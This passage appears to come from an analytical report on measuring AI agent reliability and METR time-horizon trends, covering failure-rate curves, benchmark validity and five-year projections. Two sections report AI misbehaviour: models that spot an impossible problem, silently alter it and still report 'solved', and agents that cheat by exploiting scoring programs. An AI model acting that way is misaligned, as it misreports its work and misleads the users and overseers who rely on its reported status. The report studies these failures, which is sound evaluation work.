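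Hamilton (2026) instead fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. A shape number of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower number means a falling one. Every model came out below 1, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9. This persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026. At a shape of 0.6, the 99% horizon of the agent with a 16-hour half-life would be about 50 seconds instead of 14 minutes.

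Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but in an example Ord gives in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, its 99% horizon is one twentieth as long. The curves agree where data is plentiful but differ at the very high success rates that most engineering requires, so a forecaster shouldn't read a 99% horizon off either one.

It is also unclear whether the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose the agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each group. Overall, it succeeds on 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate for all tasks would have cut 45% to 20%. The failure rate appears to fall only because nearly all of the agent's successes on long tasks come from the group it is good at.

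### Failing at random and failing the same tasks every time

Repeated attempts at the same task can reveal whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks, which a single curve can't. Two agents might each design 60 out of 100 footbridges correctly. One has a 60% chance on every bridge. The other always succeeds on the same 60 and always fails on the other 40, perhaps because those 40 have curved decks. The agents have the same average score but are useful in very different ways.

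With three attempts at each bridge, the agent that fails at random succeeds at least once on 94% of bridges and all three times on 22%. The agent that fails on curved decks gets 60% on both measures. A town that can recognise a good design should let the random agent try several times. More attempts won't help the agent that fails on curved decks, but the town can use it safely if it knows about this weakness and its own bridge is straight.

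Real agents are somewhere in between. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), as cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), found that all of an agent's attempts at a METR task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Much of the variation that looks like chance in an average success rate therefore comes from stable differences between tasks.

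Zhao uses repeated attempts to test whether the failure rate falls during a task. If the rate is constant, two successes in a row on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task, even if tasks differ in difficulty. Likewise, the 50% horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the horizon for one success. In an analysis that Zhao cites, it is shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's own analysis, no model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the rate rises, as it would if errors built up.

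This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. In METR's newer data, nine of ten leading models show the same effect across all tasks, but none does when only tasks that humans were timed completing are counted. Another explanation is that the time a task takes humans is only a rough measure of how hard it is for an agent. Researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task to decide between the two explanations.

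Agents that can solve a task often don't solve it consistently. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of a project on agent reliability, reports that all models solved substantially more tasks at least once in several attempts than they solved every time. The researchers ran each task five times with differently worded instructions, on one benchmark of general assistance and one of customer service. *New Paper*, their article in AI as Normal Technology, reports that over 18 months accuracy improved substantially but reliability only modestly. The agents' stated confidence became closer to their average success rate, but it didn't become better at separating the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. An engineer needs that distinction to decide which designs to check closely.

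### What it takes to show 99% reliability

Suppose an agent designs 100 footbridges and gets every one right. An agent that is 97% reliable would do this about 5% of the time, so the result is not good evidence that the agent is 99% reliable. Getting 300 out of 300 right is much better evidence, because an agent that is 99% reliable or worse would do this at most 4.9% of the time. METR also puts the requirement at about 300 tasks, and it would need that many in each range of task lengths.

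The tasks must also vary widely. Three hundred straight bridges on level ground wouldn't show how the agent deals with a gas main or a missing survey sheet. Han and colleagues paid their engineers $4,663 per task. At that rate, 300 tasks in only one range of lengths would cost about $1.4 million.

The scoring has to be almost perfect too. If 2% of the tasks have a wrong answer key or an impossible requirement, a perfect agent scores 98%, and no agent can show that it is 99% reliable. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found faults in at least 16% of all its tasks. Measuring reliability gets harder as the requirement gets stricter. Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to distinguish his curve from METR's at a failure rate of about one in 10,000.

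The strict footbridge question from the first section requires much less, at least 95 approved designs out of 100, but chance also affects the result. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% would pass 62% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would pass about 6%.

### Impossible problems reported as solved

Checking helps in the footbridge example only if somebody acts on what the check finds. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that models sometimes identify a fatal flaw in a problem and still report the problem as solved.

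They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one type of problem, a steel beam lies on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. Two heavy loads, one near the middle and a much larger one towards the right-hand end, make the left end lift by 3.49 mm. A gauge at the left end shows this lift in the valid version, but in the impossible version it shows that the end has moved down by 2.84 mm. Other impossible versions had a beam carrying more than the load at which it collapses, or a turbine disk spinning faster than the speed at which it bursts.

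Two independent methods of calculation confirmed every answer to within one part in a million. The researchers gave the problems to 14 models, which had no tools and were not told that some problems were flawed. Each reply had to include a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". The researchers counted a problem as rejected if the model chose "cannot solve" or left out a required answer.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 rejected between 23 and 28 each and missed 12 in total. The model stated the flaw in all 12 of those replies. In 11, it then changed the problem into a solvable one, answered that, and gave the status "solved". With the beam, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 noted that the gauge reading was inconsistent, ignored it and calculated the answer for a lifted end.

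An engineer who reads such a reply can see what happened, but a program that reads only the status will pass the numbers on to the next step. In five of the 11 replies, the change appeared only in the text, not in the structured part a program would read. Eight of the 12 missed problems were beams with a contradictory gauge. It is quite natural to distrust the gauge in those problems, so the result might be less common with other kinds of flaw.

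Older models failed in other ways. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected only three of the 30 impossible problems. In 14 cases, it made the right check but drew the wrong conclusion. In one, for instance, it concluded that the gauge confirmed the beam was still touching the bed. How well a model solved valid problems only roughly predicted how well it rejected impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected seven.

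The results also changed between runs. Claude Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three runs, but it rejected 12 in a new test with the same prompts about a day later. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its behaviour varied that much. During this second test, they also gave four models a different answer format, which replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason.

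| | Impossible problems rejected, original format | Impossible problems rejected, new format | Valid problems solved, original format | Valid problems solved, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

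A small change to the form that models fill in thus had a larger effect on the rejection of impossible problems than most differences between models did. The change is easy to make, but three of the four models also solved fewer valid problems with the new form. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected most impossible problems, the loss slightly outweighed the gain.

The study is small, with only five types of problem, which the researchers chose partly because these were hard for Claude Sonnet 5. AI raters, not engineers, judged whether a reply had stated the flaw. An agent with analysis software might do better, since it could test the gauge reading against a simulation. Even so, the study shows that a harness designer can't assume a model will stop the work after finding a mistake.

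### How reliable human engineers are

METR also had skilled professionals attempt its software tasks. In Ord's reading of the results, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. METR estimates a longer 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. However, human success fell more slowly as tasks got longer. At 12 hours it was still above 20%, whereas a constant failure rate would have reduced it to about 6%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, as Ord suggests, or the group may have included some very good engineers who did most of the long tasks successfully.

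These figures probably understate how reliable people are at work. METR notes that its participants often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and they were software specialists working on isolated problems. A bridge engineer does familiar work, knows the local codes and can ask a colleague.

Engineering firms also don't rely on one person getting everything right. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer gets 99% of the footbridge's steps right. Working alone, she would produce a correct design 82% of the time. If a second engineer catches 90% of her mistakes, this rises to 98%. An agent that gets 95% of steps right would produce a correct design only 90% of the time with the same checker, so almost five times as many of the final designs would be wrong.

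The checker might also miss more errors in an agent's designs than in a colleague's. An engineer learns where her colleagues tend to make mistakes, but an agent can make one that no experienced person would, in a document that otherwise looks finished. In EngiWorld, the leading agents declared most of their failed work complete.

An engineer who signs a design is accountable for it, so if the survey contradicts itself, she has a strong reason to stop and call the surveyor, even when the office is waiting for the design. For automated work, Yang and Wang similarly recommend a separate verifier that can refuse an answer. The strict version of the forecast question allows no human help, so the agent would have to do this checking itself and leave no more than about one uncorrected mistake in 390 steps.

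## How progress in task length is measured

Most of the evidence that agents can do increasingly long tasks comes from METR's time horizons. In its January update, METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months in its earlier estimate for 2019 to 2025. The doubling rate has held up well in reanalysis, but the horizons themselves could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and by more for the newest models.

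### From tasks to a trend line

Most benchmarks can't show a long trend because they soon saturate, and scores on their harder replacements can't be compared with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on a single scale based on how long they take a skilled human.

METR uses tasks that a program can score. Its January 2026 set has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The longer tasks include five machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. One of the longest tasks is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without counting any twice. It takes people an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, according to *The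 latest AI scaling graph*.

A long task has to be one piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Designing a footbridge would count as one long task, because its steps depend on one another.

METR pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

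Next, each model attempts every task, usually six to eight times, in a harness that METR has adjusted on a separate small set of tasks. Every attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability p of success on a task that takes a human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The slope β measures how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's passes and failures most probable, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

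Suppose an invented agent attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths:

| Human time | Tasks solved | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 of 10 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 7 of 10 | 68% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 10 | 32% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 10 | 9% |

The best fit has h = 2 hours and β = 1.09. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore two hours, although none of the tasks takes two hours.

Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double along that line. The horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or about 7.5 doublings of 4.7 months each.

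A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves for models released up to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that exponential growth occurred. They point out that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth.

### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

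*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons for most of the models below. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
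| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. Lee reports that David Rein of METR stressed the measurement was "extremely noisy". Opus 4.6 is clearly better than its predecessors, but METR can't tell from its data whether the model can do tasks twice as long. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives only a lower bound because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks.

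The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours. These changes made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A correction in March then lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

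A 20-day difference in doubling time has a large effect over a year. If horizons double every 109 days, they grow about tenfold in a year, which is the figure in the commentary *METR Time Horizons*. If they double every 89 days, they grow 17-fold. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, they would grow about threefold.

METR had reason to add still longer tasks because, as it noted in February 2026, the tasks that most affected the results in its original set mostly took people eight hours or less. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another update METR published on 20 November, adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage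 by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models are weaker at tasks that require judgement.

The longer tasks let METR measure more capable models, but the human times for these tasks are estimates, because few people will spend several weeks on a test problem and METR would need several people for each task. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not rise with human time among longer tasks as it did among shorter ones.

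### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Until the November update, no METR task took a person more than 30 hours. If an agent does well on the longest tasks, its horizon depends on how METR extends the curve beyond them. Suppose an agent solves 90% of 16-hour tasks, and those are the longest tasks in the set. Its horizon would be about 120 hours with the slope from the worked example, but about 620 hours with a slope of 0.6, which is roughly what Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons imply.

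In March 2026, METR tested how much its results depended on choices like this. It considered the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the difference for Opus 4.6 came from the public machine-learning research problems, including one that it solved every time and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

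The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because tasks with overestimated times are more likely to rank among the longest. That would make the best models' horizons too long.

To estimate the effect of errors in the human times, METR added more random error to them, measured how much the horizon rose, and worked backwards to what it would be with no error. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as the data already contains, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes rose by 150%.

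The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, but the logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures. Fitting them flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve can cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results on short tasks had improved. Other reasonable curves reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for every model.

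### Cheating

An agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, for example by finding and copying the expected answers. METR searches for such attempts automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR settles the scores. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating.

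A few attempts can produce a range like this. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 57% if it excludes them and 70% if it counts them as successes. With a slope of 0.6, the corresponding horizons are about 8, 26 and 66 hours.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who needs a working design, such as a town that wants a bridge, since a design that passes the automated check only by exploiting a flaw in it is no use. But this scoring rule can also understate an agent's abilities, because an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

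### Whose time counts

The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they start each task without knowing the project. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the code would often be much faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, cites an estimate of up to ten times faster, which would cut a 12-hour task to as little as 72 minutes.

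The same commentary compares METR's horizons with records of how employees of AI companies use agents. After an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The commentary's estimates of the models' 80% horizons are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. These estimates are based on the models' general capability scores because METR hadn't measured the horizons, so errors in the estimates could account for part of the gap.

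Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges much of the second point, noting that few of its tasks limit resources or punish mistakes severely, among other differences from real work. A footbridge project does both, since the town has a fixed budget and can't easily replace a foundation in the wrong place. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That is a reasonable objection to reading "12 hours" as a day and a half of an engineer's work, but it goes too far if it also means ignoring how much longer the tasks agents can complete have become.

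### Why the doubling time is more robust

Many of these problems affect the length of the horizons more than their rate of growth. For example, if specialists could do every task in a tenth of the time, every horizon would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

Errors that mostly affect the newest models change the slope, though often only modestly over a long period. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 rises from 4.7 months to 5.1. Over the shorter period from o1 to Opus 4.6, it rises from 3.4 months to 4.0. Claims that progress has recently accelerated therefore depend more on the newest models' uncertain horizons than claims about the long-term trend do.

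*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), tested the effect of the human times more systematically by varying how the analysis treated those that were uncertain or missing. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

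METR measures how long a task takes people by averaging only the successful attempts. If three engineers finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR counts it as a two-hour task. The failures suggest that the task takes people longer than that, and that an agent that completes it should be credited with a longer horizon. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's own correction for random errors lowers them, so it is unclear whether the published horizons are too long or too short overall.

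Stronger engineers may have done the harder tasks, a possible bias that the author couldn't test. This would make the recorded times for hard tasks too short relative to those for easy ones. If an average engineer would need twice as long on tasks at Opus 4.6's level but the same time on those at GPT-4's level, the doubling time between the two models would be about 4.1 months instead of 4.7, so progress would have been faster than METR's figures imply.

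### Does a doubling always mean the same thing?

METR's logistic curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using results from 26 models on all 228 tasks. They let difficulty rise at different rates for different task lengths and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. At other lengths, the relationship was close to what METR assumes.

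Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. Most of that easier range lies between GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes and o1's of 40, so the progress between the two models was probably smaller than the progress needed for the next tenfold increase, from 40 minutes to almost 7 hours.

The new curve predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. It mainly changed horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, in some cases by more than METR's confidence intervals allowed, so there is less reason to revise the series for long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After they rescaled the scores, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. METR's line may therefore be a good record of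 ability at software tasks even where the conversion into hours is wrong.

Gregory Lewis, a critic they cite, objects more generally that capability has no scale with equal units. If one model scores higher than another on a benchmark, it is probably better at whatever the benchmark measures, but we can't infer from the scores how much better. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same limitation. The step from corundum at 9 to diamond at 10 is far larger in measured hardness than the step from 8 to 9.

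Each additional hour of task length needn't represent the same gain in capability. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require a large improvement in a model, while going from 50 hours to 100 may require a small one, or the reverse. This makes it hard to establish that progress is accelerating. If a 20-hour task is only slightly harder than a two-hour task for agents that can do the latter, their horizons will grow faster even if the models improve at the same pace as before. This effect could partly explain the fall in the doubling time from seven months to 89 days.

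Some useful claims don't require a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in capability. Researchers can still rank models, and "this agent solves half of the 16-hour tasks in METR's set" means the same thing however ability relates to time. The doubling time describes how quickly the tasks agents can do have lengthened, and researchers can check a forecast of next year's horizon without deciding how much "better" the models have become.

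These claims depend on the time a task takes people being a good predictor of whether agents will fail at it. Human time predicts failure well on METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak relationship on tasks that involve understanding video. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues also found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. To measure progress on footbridge design in hours of human work, researchers would first have to time engineers on many designs and check that agents fail more often on the ones that take longer.

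## Why the same measurements give different five-year projections

Five-year projections from METR's measurements range from a 50% horizon of three working months to one of more than 800 working years, depending on the doubling time the forecaster chooses. The projections below start at 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and use a working year of 2,000 hours. A horizon that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(60/D) in 60 months.

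| Doubling time | Growth in five years | Horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 104,000-fold | 830 working years |
| 7 months | 380-fold | 3 working years |
| 12 months | 32-fold | 3 working months |

METR's long-run doubling time is seven months, and its estimate for models since 2024 was close to 3.6 months before the January update. The updated figure of 89 days gives a five-year projection of about 12,000 working years. A doubling time of 12 months would mean that progress slows a great deal.

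The starting horizon matters much less than the doubling time. If Claude Mythos Preview's true horizon were 8 hours, every projection in the table would be half as long, and agents would reach any given horizon one doubling later. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* makes the same comparison for OpenAI's o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes. With one doubling every 218 days, agents would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. Doubling times twice as long would add another 4.8 years, but if o1's true horizon were half as long, that would add only 0.6 years.

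The choice of doubling time matters more at high success rates. Suppose that one engineer needs 300 hours to design a footbridge and that METR's horizons applied to bridge design, which they probably don't. The 50% horizon would then exceed 300 hours in all three projections. METR (2026) calculates the horizon at any other success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope of the fitted curve. With a slope of 0.6, about that of Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% horizon would be 4 hours if horizons double every 12 months, 45 hours at 7 months and 12,000 hours at 3.6 months. Only the 3.6-month doubling time would satisfy the strict version of the forecast question. These 95% horizons are very rough, since METR has too few tasks to measure success rates that high.

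### What an 830-year task would be

METR could not time a person on an 830-year task. Many engineers would share a project of that size, and they would have to agree on designs and deal with clients for years. METR's tasks are all self-contained, and an agent that does well on them may not be good at working with other engineers or with clients.

Even a three-year horizon is ambiguous. METR (2026) asks whether it would mean that an agent can replace an employee on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. METR's data can't answer this because none of its tasks had an agent exchange several messages with a person. The 830-year figure is best read as a sign that, at this rate, agents would exceed what the measure can capture well before 2031.

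### Constant, slowing and accelerating growth

All three projections assume that the doubling time stays constant. This is exponential growth, where h₀ is the horizon today and t is the time from now:

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/D)

An S-shaped curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, starts out almost exponentially and then levels off at a ceiling C:

h(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − t\*)))

Here k sets how fast the horizon grows early on, and t\* is the turning point, when the horizon reaches half its ceiling. After that, it gains fewer hours each month than the month before.

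Growth can also be faster than exponential. In hyperbolic growth, for example, the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date t∞ (A is a constant):

h(t) = A / (t∞ − t)

A small change in the doubling time is enough to move from one kind of growth to another. Suppose that the next doubling takes seven months and that each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, the same time, or 10% less:

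| Each doubling takes | Horizon after one year | Horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 51 hours | 9 working months |
| The same time | 53 hours | 3 working years |
| 10% less time | 55 hours | 2,900 working years |

After one year, METR couldn't tell these cases apart. After five years, their projected time horizons differ by a factor of several thousand. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the projected horizon becomes infinite after 70 months.

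Current measurements also give forecasters little information about the ceiling of an S-curve. Suppose an exponential curve with a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of 3 hours today. An S-curve with the same early growth gives 2 hours 55 minutes if its ceiling is 100 hours, and 3 hours if its ceiling is 10,000 hours. This five-minute difference is far smaller than METR's measurement error. Five years later, the horizon would be 92 hours with the lower ceiling and about 1,020 hours with the higher one.

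A forecaster who fits an S-curve to data from only its early part can get almost any ceiling. METR's researchers gave this as a reason not to forecast with one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they wrote that as long as the trend in horizons shows no sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

### A plateau predicted for 2026

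This objection is much weaker if the turning point has already passed, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). In February 2026, they fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found a turning point on 6 June 2025. In METR's data at the time, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes that August. An S-curve that was halfway up in June, at about two hours, therefore has a ceiling of about four hours.

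The early turning point in Ge and colleagues' curve depends partly on how they fitted it. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being off by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, which gives much more weight to the newest models. For example, a 10% error for GPT-5 is 14 minutes, and it counts about twelve times as much as predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4, whose measured horizon is 4 minutes. So their curve mostly describes progress since late 2024, a period when horizons grew by a fairly steady number of minutes each month.

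They also proposed a model that explains why growth might look exponential before it levels off. It splits a model's horizon into the ability of the base model and the benefit of reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with o1 in 2024:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, which is zero for models that don't reason, while γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Both b and r follow S-curves. The formula multiplies them because reasoning helps a strong base model more than a weak one. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with staggered turning points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and stops growing soon after the last turning point. On this view, METR's trend continues only if a new source of improvement arrives each time an old one levels off.

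The fitted turning points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

The model's mean squared error was 204, compared with 27 for the simple S-curve, 340 for METR's exponential, and 2,875 for a version of the model in which both components grow exponentially. We can learn little about the shape of growth from this comparison. The exponential version of the model is the same curve as METR's when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success rates on individual tasks but scored it on horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

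Newer models soon exceeded the simple S-curve's ceiling. METR's new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so for a fair comparison the ceiling should rise by about as much, from four hours to six. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of 12 hours, but the low end of its interval was 5.3 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours is much stronger evidence. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026, ranks the paper first among premature predictions of a plateau, ahead of official forecasts that kept expecting the growth of solar power to level off.

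The two-part model is harder to test because its plateau starts only in the second half of 2026. Its projection for the first half was too low, but so was METR's. In its original paper, METR expected a one-month horizon around mid-2029, with a doubling time of 207 days. That implies a horizon of about 4 hours in mid-2026, or 6 to 7 hours after the same 55% adjustment. METR reportedly found in its November update that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a plateau. But the update appeared less than six months after the predicted turning point, and an S-curve gains the most hours per month then, so a slowdown might not be visible yet.

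Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are. The abstract of their conference version repeats this aim, but its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is much more confident. Their own simple S-curve failed within months, which is good evidence that the forecasts are fragile.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

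METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argues that horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially if developers ever build a system that can do every task a human expert can, however long, with a success rate of at least 50%. Such a system would have an infinite 50% horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. The paper adds that an infinite horizon would not make a system all-powerful.

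The argument is sound but of little use for forecasting the next five years. It assumes that such a system will exist, and it doesn't establish when the acceleration would begin. Horizons could double at a constant rate until 2040 and grow faster only after that.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for faster growth using a different measure, which compares agents with METR's human participants. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the horizon here is the task length beyond which people do better than the agent. The horizon in the title is about 3.7 million working years.

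This measure is extremely sensitive to the slopes of the fitted curves. Suppose that people succeed half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and an agent succeeds half the time on 5-hour tasks, with slopes of 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. The agent would then do better than people on tasks of up to about 2,000 hours. If its slope were 0.55 instead, it would do better on tasks of up to about 850,000 hours, or more than 400 working years. METR has no tasks nearly that long, so these figures come entirely from extending the two curves. Still, an agent could do better than people on long tasks while failing many of them.

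A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projects when an "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over programming work, will first exist. The projected date depends heavily on how much acceleration is assumed. One parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", sets how much harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to METR, changing this parameter alone can move the date between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to set it with. The end of 2031 falls inside that range, so anyone who uses the model for the five-year forecast largely decides the answer by choosing this number.

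### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, tried to settle which shape is right with a method from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together with the trend in ability over time. Difficulty depends on how long the task takes a human, but it can also vary among tasks of the same length. This variation was large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as difficult for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long.

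The author then fitted four shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025:

| Trend in ability | What it means for the horizon |
|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential growth |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential |
| Power law | Faster or slower than exponential, depending on the data |
| Saturating | Levels off at a ceiling |

All four predicted successes and failures almost equally well, each with an average squared gap of 0.067 between the predicted probability and the result. Including older models, back to GPT-2, didn't change this, although their trend has a bend that no single smooth curve captures well.

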